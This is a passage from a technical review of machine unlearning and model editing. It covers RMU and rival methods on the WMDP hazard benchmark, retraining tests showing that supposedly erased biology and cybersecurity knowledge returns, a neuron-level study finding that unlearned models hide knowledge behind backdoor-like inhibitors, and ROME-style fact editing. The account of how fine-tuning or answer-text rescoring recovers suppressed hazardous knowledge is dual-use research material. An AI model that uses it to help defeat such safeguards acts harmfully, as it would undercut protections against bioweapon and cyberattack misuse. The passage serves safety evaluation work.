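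*SAUL* (2026) made a fairer comparison by tuning every method until it brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on WMDP, then using MMLU to measure how much general ability remained. Its own method kept an MMLU score of 54.2%, against 54.0% for BLUR and 53.5% for Sharp Min-Max. The lead over BLUR is smaller than the margin of error. A method designed to resist relearning kept only 41.4%, which suggests that making an erasure last can further reduce a model's general ability.

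*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, beat RMU on both parts of WMDP for both models it compared, with slightly higher MMLU scores. OrthoGrad, a 2025 method, changes the weights in directions that should not interfere with the retained text. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, it lowered Llama-3-8B's biology score from 69.1% to 27.4%. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60.1% to 53.8% and its score on the safe neighbouring questions from 100% to 38%.

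Ranking these methods by their published numbers would be a mistake. In the original paper, Zephyr-7B scores 57.1% on MMLU after RMU, but in the null-space paper's run of RMU it scored 23.0%, which is below chance. Diamant and colleagues got 40.2% when they used RMU to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B. RMU's results evidently depend heavily on the model and on the settings for c and α, so a new method can appear to beat RMU easily if RMU was poorly tuned.

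The newer methods have mostly reduced the loss of general knowledge, which was already small in 2024. There is less sign of progress in preserving knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous ones. Of the five methods that Diamant and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B, SimNPO kept more safe biology than the others, at 67%, but also more hazardous biology, at 45.6%. None of the other four kept half of the safe biology.

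### Knowledge that attackers and defenders share

Better methods might reduce these losses, but some would remain because research and misuse can depend on the same facts. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous both need to know how the virus enters human cells and which changes help it escape the immune system. Even a method that erased only those facts would leave the model unable to provide them to either person.

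Li and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing mainly knowledge that helps attackers and leaving out defensive knowledge such as laboratory safety procedures. They still had to make debatable choices, such as including 228 questions on viral vectors, viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells. Vectors are important in gene therapy, but Li and colleagues judged that knowledge about them could do harm and would be of little use to the general public.

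Li and colleagues think biology is a better candidate for erasure than cybersecurity. A model could forget the history of bioweapons programmes, for instance, without becoming much worse at helping to develop treatments. In cybersecurity, most knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, because defenders find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. They therefore consider the cybersecurity questions more useful for measuring what a model knows than for deciding what to erase.

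Erasing security knowledge could also make a model less safe for users who mean no harm. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a coding assistant for a page where customers can search for products. A common mistake is to insert whatever the customer types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker enter their own commands. A model whose knowledge of this attack has been erased may make this mistake, or overlook it when reviewing existing code.

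Barez and colleagues call these gaps blind spots, and they point out that a model may need some dangerous knowledge to recognise and refuse dangerous requests. They present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens. The large falls in computer security scores after RMU make it plausible, but multiple-choice scores don't measure how many more vulnerabilities a model would write into a real program.

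Li and colleagues gave the usual reply to the dual-use problem, which is that a company can keep two versions of the model and reserve the unaltered one for approved virologists and security professionals. They noted that OpenAI had already given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do, much as banks do.

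This works well for a virologist at a large institute, who can easily prove who she is. It is less helpful to a student or a programmer at a small firm, who may need the same knowledge but have nothing to show a company's vetting team. It also leaves the blind spots in place, because the shopkeeper would get the version without knowledge of the attack. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because no company can check who uses them.

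For companies that do control access, though, the two versions make erasure clearly useful. Most people never ask how to make a virus spread more easily, so they would lose little by using the erased version. A company might reasonably give the general public a model that is poor at virology if it was confident that the hazardous knowledge was really out of reach.

### How official reports took up the idea

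Within months, the idea appeared in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The interim edition, published in May 2024, had 75 contributors, including experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Its section on removing hazardous capabilities stated that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including those useful for making explosives, bioweapons and chemical weapons or for carrying out cyberattacks. It added that the methods often lack robustness and can have unwanted side effects.

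The endorsement came partly from people who worked on the subject. The report's writing group included Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the WMDP paper, and Stephen Casper, who later wrote with Barez and colleagues about the limits of unlearning. The report is therefore better evidence that specialists took the idea seriously than that the idea had passed an independent test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the same series in February 2026, is more positive about the benefit of these methods and more explicit about their drawback. It says they can make models "substantially safer" but also prevent some positive uses of the erased capabilities. Besides biological threats, it gives a second example, stopping image generators from producing realistic pictures of naked people.

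The 2024 edition described removing capabilities, but the 2026 report more modestly describes algorithms that "suppress" them. It also discusses making open-weight models that resist harmful fine-tuning, a use that Li and colleagues had excluded from their plan, and concludes that this has so far been hard to do robustly.

Neither report establishes how much safer erasure makes a model. The WMDP results don't answer Cooper and colleagues' objection to the 2024 endorsement, that innocent information can be combined dangerously, because the benchmark measures only whether a model can pick the right option out of four. Answering that objection would require comparing how far people get with a difficult biological or computing task using the original model and using the model with the knowledge erased.

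## Checking whether erased knowledge is gone

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on a four-option test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model may have lost most of the knowledge or only stopped showing it, and the score can't distinguish between the two because the test records only which letter the model picks. A model that answers "A" every time would also score about 25%, and so might one that works out the right answer but then loses it to interference in its later layers.

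*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reviews earlier studies showing that supposedly unlearned answers could return, sometimes after only a change in question format.

Tests that look inside the model can also miss knowledge that remains. Researchers sometimes train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Probes find little in models treated with RMU, yet people have still gotten hazardous answers from those models with carefully written prompts. A probe can only use the activations a given prompt produces, and the weights may hold knowledge that doesn't appear in them.

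Another check is to retrain the model on the erased material and count the training steps needed to relearn it. Quick relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there, but nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost it would learn the same material, so the count has no baseline. If the tester asks about the same facts used in the retraining, a good score may mean only that the model has learned them again.

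### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but in an imagined second world it dates from 1949. A developer in each world trains a model and then erases the date by the same method. If the method removes the fact, the two models' weights differ only through random variation in training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from.

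In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge about the twentieth century rules out a founding date in the Stone Age, and erasing one date won't change that.

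A developer could meet the standard for personal data by fully deleting one article about the WHO and still leave the date in the model, because a thousand other articles mention it.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, since that would take many training runs in both worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment.

### The retraining test

The tester needs a set of facts that the developer claims to have erased, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help you guess that the arcade game Pac-Man was released in 1980. The tester randomly splits the facts into two groups, T and V, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and then asks it about V.

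The model can't learn V from T. If the erasure removed both groups of facts, the model will learn T and keep guessing at V. But if the erasure put a general block on facts of this kind, training on T may weaken the block and bring back the answers to V. Any answers to V that return, beyond what guessing explains, must have remained in the weights after the erasure.

If accuracy on V recovers, this is strong evidence that the method only hid the facts. If it stays low, this is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because another attack might still succeed. Deeb and Roger would judge a method by the highest accuracy on V that any attacker could reach using the weights and T, and retraining is one such attack. They point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T would not uncover V.

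In an invented example, a developer wants to erase 500 historical dates from a model. On four-option questions about these dates, where guessing gives 25%, the model scores 70% before unlearning and 27% afterwards. A tester then reteaches it 400 of the dates, and it scores 65% on the other 100.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After reteaching the other 400 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 held-out dates | 70% | 27% | 65% |
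| Share of answers known, allowing for guesses | 60% | 3% | 53% |

Deeb and Roger's measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. If the original model's accuracy stays at 70% after retraining, the recovery rate is 65/70, or 93%.

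If the knowledge were truly gone, accuracy on the held-out dates would stay near 25%, however well the model had relearned the other 400. With only 100 questions, luck alone could put the score anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so 30% would not be good evidence that the knowledge remained. But the recovery rate for true removal would be 25/70, or 36%, rather than zero, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both accuracies makes the rate zero for true removal. In this example, the corrected rate is (65 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 89%.

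### What came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, with four sets of facts:

| Set | Contents | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the twentieth century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, sorted into ten categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
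| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

The third set is small because an automatic filter removed many WMDP questions that overlap, along with many that had nothing wrong with them. Some of the overlapping questions repeat another question in different words. Others test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code will return, that a model could learn from T and apply to V.

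Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other ways of erasing the facts. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on wrong answers to each question, which is a cruder way of implanting false beliefs than the invented documents other researchers have used. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They also used plain sentences to erase the facts but multiple-choice questions to test for them, because a method should erase a fact in whatever form it appears.

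Gradient difference and RMU both appeared to work at first, while training on wrong answers lowered accuracy less. After retraining, however, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts.

Part of that 88% comes from guessing. If the original model scored 70%, as in the example, the unlearned model would have recovered to about 62%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge had never been removed. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

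Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods had failed only because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge. They applied RMU with increasing strength on the Years set. Retraining still recovered the dates, even when RMU had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. A developer can therefore badly damage a model without removing the targeted knowledge.

### Whether the test can be trusted

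A test for hidden knowledge should find it in a model known to have some. Deeb and Roger built such a model. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly, and then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The unlearning did not change the layers that had stored the birthdays, so the information had to still be there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was still 82% on the others. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back up to 83%.

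The test should also detect no knowledge in a model that never had it. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T. This is a little above 25%, partly because it is the best result from several training settings.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so what looks like recovered knowledge may be knowledge the tester supplied. The objection is fair for tests that reteach the facts they ask about. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem, and the 31.2% result suggests that they succeeded with the birthdays.

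For the pretrained facts, they have no model that never saw the material, so they have to argue that the facts are independent of one another. Two of the remaining cybersecurity questions, for instance, concern ways of hiding what a program does from someone analysing it, and a model that relearned one answer might guess better at the other. Such links may explain some of the recovery, but they are unlikely to explain nearly all of it, because each round of retraining used only 628 facts and the same thing happened with unrelated historical dates.

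A bigger limitation is that the test covers only facts. To check whether a model has lost the ability to write code, a tester would have to divide coding into two unrelated parts, but practice in one kind of programming helps with another. So the test can't confirm that a model has lost a capability, which is often what a developer most wants to know.

### A correction about invented facts

In the first version of the paper, the invented birthdays also came back. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the result changed.

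With the corrected data, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Since the original model's accuracy was at most 100%, the accuracy of these unlearned models was also below 35%, close to that of a model that had never seen the birthdays. Judging by this test, those two methods removed most of the information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse than what it learns in pretraining. This explanation is a guess based on only one set of fine-tuned facts. Whatever the cause, the same two methods removed facts learned in fine-tuning but failed to remove facts learned in pretraining, so removing the first kind is poor evidence that a method can remove the second.

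This matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, whose 200 fictional authors also enter the model through fine-tuning. A method might erase everything the model learned about these authors and still leave its knowledge of virology in place. The bias seems to consistently make methods look better than they are.

Invented facts still have an advantage, because researchers can train a comparison model that never saw them, which they can't do with real facts such as the date of a coronation. Researchers could keep this advantage by mixing invented facts into the pretraining text and erasing them afterwards, but few can afford a pretraining run. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone proposing a method for dangerous knowledge test it on facts from pretraining, state whether the aim is to remove the information or make it harder to reach, and release the treated models so others can check them.

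### Twenty-three unlearned models

Two years later, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked inside models from which others had tried to erase knowledge, to see whether it was still there. They conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

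Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a study of 23 publicly available models that used all 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. By the usual scoring, the unlearning was a success, because the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance and their general performance had held up.

Shone and Dunlap then rescored the models by comparing the probability each model gave to the text of each answer, ignoring the option letters. Suppose a harmless question asks which port secure websites normally use, and the options are 21, 80, 443 and 3306. A model may pick a letter more or less at random but still give "443" the highest probability. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

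This evidence complements the retraining test, in which testers may supply the knowledge themselves. Here, nobody taught the models anything before measuring them.

The figure counts models in which more than half of the known answers still came first, but a model could meet that condition after losing much of what it knew. The 25% baseline may also be too low. The wording of an answer can give it away, so a model that had never read about cybersecurity might rank the correct answer first more than a quarter of the time. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may hold it in a form that this measurement doesn't detect.

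### How the models hide it

Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. When a neuron responds to a piece of text, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of the response, to the running result that the layers pass along. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after unlearning and found two main patterns in the changes.

In one case, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. The noise they add disrupts the calculation of the answer without deleting the knowledge that the calculation uses. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular trigger, which here is the subject itself.

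The methods that did best on the standard test work like this, at least partly because the test rewards failure on one subject and normal behaviour on the rest. RMU's formula encourages the same combination, with one term for hazardous text and another for harmless text. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) had already proposed a similar mechanism to explain Deeb and Roger's result, in which unlearning adds an inhibitor that works only in certain contexts. If one inhibitor hides many facts, that would explain why retraining on some of them uncovers the others.

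The other pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand tampering). The model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in its last layers. These methods also disrupt how the model handles text on other subjects. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), reports that they act through neurons that were already active on every kind of text, and strengthen those neurons' response by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times with TAR.

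Shone and Dunlap studied public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. Infobae points out that they also didn't measure whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than finding a weakness in a real system and exploiting it. Inc. Russia, which also covered the study, adds that results for particular models and methods don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

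### Why training tends to hide knowledge

Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), suggests why removal is so difficult. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons have other uses. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who silenced this neuron to erase knowledge of the tool could make the model worse at answering questions about the New Testament.

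Unlearning methods penalise that kind of side effect through the retain set. The easiest way to suppress the target subject while preserving other abilities is to leave their shared structure alone and add something that interferes with it when the target subject comes up. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that most methods change the weights very little, so the structure behind an ability survives and later training only has to reconnect it. Anthropic saw the same weakness in an unlearning method that it compared with its own removable modules.

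Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that erased dangerous information might not score well on today's benchmarks, because it would also remove related, harmless knowledge. If so, researchers who pick the method with the best scores are favoring methods that hide the information instead of erasing it. Shone and Dunlap also doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't listed in the forget set, and they suggest separating such material during training instead.

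Others are still trying to remove knowledge after training. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, agree that current methods consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge, and blame this on updates that aren't selective enough. Their method identifies the patterns that a hazardous text shares with ordinary text, such as grammar and common vocabulary. It removes these before calculating how to change the weights, so that the change targets only what is specific to the unwanted fact. They say that this removes facts robustly without disrupting general performance. The idea is plausible, but the method could still fail when other people test it, as RMU did after first looking successful.

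The LessWrong post favours distillation, in which a developer trains a second network to imitate the answers of the unlearned one. The second network cannot copy the first's hidden knowledge as long as none of it appears in those answers during training. Distillation takes far more computing time than ordinary unlearning.

### When hiding the knowledge is enough

Knowledge left in the weights arguably matters little in practice if it never appears in the model's answers, because a chatbot user can't retrain the model or inspect its neurons. Deeb and Roger partly agree. They call removal a stronger property than safety strictly requires, since it may be enough to make the information very hard to reach.

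The reply is good for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company can watch for attacks, change the model when one succeeds, and combine suppression with refusals and filters. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it can repeat the erasure afterwards, as Li and colleagues proposed.

How much suppression adds depends on whether it fails on the same attempts as the other safeguards. Suppose refusals and filters stop 99 out of 100 attempts, and suppression would stop nine out of ten of the rest. If the failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If the odd phrasing that gets past the refusals also avoids triggering the noise, about one in 100 still gets through. Deeb and Roger warn that people tend to overestimate how well a model resists such prompts, because nobody can try them all. RMU withstood many automated attacks but failed against people who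 wrote their prompts by hand.

A company that relies on suppression would therefore be wrong to tell a regulator that the model no longer contains the knowledge, or to relax its other safeguards on that basis.

The reply fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights can retrain the model as Deeb and Roger did, in private and as often as they like. The retraining test therefore closely resembles the attack the developer has to fear, and a recovery rate of 88% means that the erasure offers little protection.

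Completely removing the knowledge would at least force an attacker to find the dangerous documents and train the model on them. If the knowledge is only hidden, people who never had those documents can still get it from the model.

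## Changing a single fact by editing weights: ROME

Most unlearning methods train a model until it fails on a subject, without first finding the weights that store the answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for those weights and overwrote them, one fact at a time. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), became the first widely used way to write a chosen fact into a language model. They built it to study how models store facts, but other researchers soon developed it into a practical tool.

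### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a model like GPT-2 has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately with two matrices (tables of weights). The first matrix turns the token's activations into a new list of numbers. The second, W, turns that list into the output that the layer adds to its running result.

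Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key and the output as a value. After the model has processed "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower, and the value contains what the model associates with it, including Seattle. The model looks up the fact by multiplying the key k by the weight matrix W to get the value v, so Wk = v. One matrix can hold a great many key-value pairs, at least approximately, but they all share the same weights.

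To find out which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues ran each sentence through the model in three ways, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. They gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations.
2. They ran the sentence again but added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model was less likely to answer "Seattle".
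3. They kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token in one layer, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

The test covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original activation only at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, so ROME makes its change there.

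Causal tracing shows that information about a fact passes through a layer, but not that the fact is stored only there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. Meng and colleagues themselves suspect that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the new answer, but the old one may survive elsewhere.

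### Writing in the new fact

Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the tower's key, k, by running its name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the results. It then searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it replaces W with a new matrix W′:

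W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the developer wants and the one the layer gives now. The matrix C summarises the keys that come up in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia by multiplying each key by its transpose and adding up the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k is exactly v. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ disturbs the existing pairs least in total.

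A layer with two dimensions is enough to see what happens. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every key as it is, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The current value Wk is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The matrix added to W has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the result is:

W′ = a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has nothing in common with k and keeps its value. But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with k, and its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), although nobody asked for that. In general, the value for any other key q changes by

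(v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀq) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

For (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so this key gets 60% of the change meant for k. If k is the key for the Space Needle, q might be a similar key for another Seattle landmark.

C⁻¹ reduces such side effects on average by steering the change away from directions that many ordinary keys use, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact stays the same. A later method, AlphaEdit, is meant to protect other facts by allowing only changes that leave the values for a sample of other keys unchanged. In the example, fully protecting the value for (0.6, 0.8) would move the value for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for such changes, though each additional protected fact reduces that room.

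### How well one edit works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they had compiled, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, as percentages:

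| Method | False answer preferred, original wording | False answer preferred, reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning either spread the false answer to nearly all similar subjects or failed to produce it when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL made up details to match, such as that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had mistakenly done before the edit.

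A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" may still name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle, and changing that answer takes a second edit.

### Facts that depend on the edited one

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and a visitor would pay in euros. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits carry over to such consequences. Their benchmark has 4,000 edits with six kinds of test. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then get all of these right:

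- Prince is a sibling of Nicholas.
- The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Nicholas as a sibling.
- Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has the same new brother.
- Tyka Nelson is still his sister.
- His mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already recall before the edit. Even so, the editing methods' average accuracy across the tests ranged from 38% to 66%. The models nearly always answered correctly when the subject appeared under another name, but did much worse on questions about an edit's logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on the logical questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The researchers think popular subjects are harder because the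 model stores more facts about them that have to change.

In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently infer many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so the weakness lies largely in how ROME stores the fact.

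One likely reason is the order in which a model computes. To say which country the Space Needle is in, it has to look up the city and then the city's country. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called "hopping too late", in which later layers lack the intermediate result they need for the next step. The paper's remedy, redundant editing, raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 96% increase, which implies that accuracy rose from about 16% to only about 32%. Redundant editing also made the edits less specific and the text less natural.

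Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, doubt that an edited model has learned a fact at all. They edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. The models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", even when the edit itself had used the sentence with "not". All nine editing methods they tested failed this way on all four datasets.

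Liu and colleagues blame the editing methods, which find the change that most efficiently produces the word "English" after the name but don't teach the model when not to say it. Language models can be poor at negation anyway, so editing may not have caused all of these failures. But the edited models also did much worse when asked whether the new statement was true or false, which involves no negation.

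These results make ROME a poor way to change what a model believes, if believing something includes drawing conclusions from it. Training on many invented documents takes more work, but it is meant to change beliefs in this sense.

### Editing under realistic conditions

By 2025, papers on editing routinely reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct real mistakes that Llama-2-7b-chat had made on ordinary quiz questions, then scored its answers as a user would. The average success rate was 38.5%.

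Most of the gap came from two practices in earlier tests. Testers fed the model the correct beginning of the answer while it was answering, so an early mistake couldn't lead to later ones. They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. An edited model asked when April Fools' Day ends might begin with the expected "April 1st" and continue "ends at noon on April 2nd", and the old tests would count that as correct.

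The average understates ROME's performance, because two of the other methods did very badly. ROME corrected 58.5% of the mistakes, and 69.1% on the newer Llama-3-8b. That is useful for a research tool but too unreliable for a developer who needs to fix a particular error, unless someone checks each edit.

A developer would also want to make many corrections. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on each of three models, and the models also lost nearly all the unrelated knowledge in the test. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that a model first forgets earlier edits gradually and then suddenly stops functioning.

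*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the sudden collapse to how the original code implemented the method, and made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with a corrected version. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues used the corrected version. MEMIT also breaks down. It is a successor from ROME's inventors that spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a Llama 3 model held up through about ten rounds of 100 MEMIT edits, then deteriorated rapidly. The study links this to damage in a few dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend.

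Newer methods last much longer:

- *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that four earlier editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, lost nearly all general ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method got through 20,877 without collapsing.
- *BetaEdit* (2026) tested its method to 10,000 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found three editors that stayed largely stable up to 30,000.
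- *UltraEdit* (2025) claims stability up to two million.

Keeping a model up to date could require edits on this scale. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) collected over 500,000 questions and answers from five months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts.

A model can remain stable after editing and still be damaged in ways that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with several methods, then asked the model about unedited facts, giving it one correct document, one outdated one and one designed to mislead for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT. It fell to 47.1% after a cautious form of fine-tuning, even though the model's MMLU score did not change.

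This test was deliberately hard, with two bad documents for every question, so losses in everyday use would probably be smaller. Still, a model that relies on a database could make more mistakes after its developer corrects it if the correction makes it worse at judging documents. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, MMLU scores fell to chance while the standard measure of edit success stayed at 100%.

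### Erasing a concept with the same kind of change

ROME can also erase what a layer stores for k, by setting v to zero. In the two-dimensional example, if v is (0, 0) instead of (0, 1), the layer returns (0, 0) for k. But erasing a whole subject this way would require listing every fact the model knows about it and editing each one.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the same feed-forward matrix but target a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. The matrix consists of many lists of numbers, one per neuron, and each list usually mixes several concepts. Their method, PISCES, separates them in four steps:

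1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks each list down into simpler components, or features.
2. An automatic search finds features that promote words connected with the concept, and a person checks the selection.
3. PISCES picks out the lists in which those features are strong and makes the features negative, so that they now work against the concept.
4. It puts each list back together and returns it to the model.

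Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from each of two small models. For a version of the retraining test, they then fine-tuned the models on text about each concept, leaving out passages that contained the test answers. The table gives each result as a percentage of the original model's score:

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning |
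|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU score almost the same in every column except the last. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which compared them on eight concepts, also found them close. In open-ended questioning, models treated with PISCES still got 6.5% and 5.3% of the answers right, against 8.2% and 4.8% with RMU. Retraining restores less of the knowledge after PISCES than after RMU, but it still restores half to two-thirds of the original accuracy.

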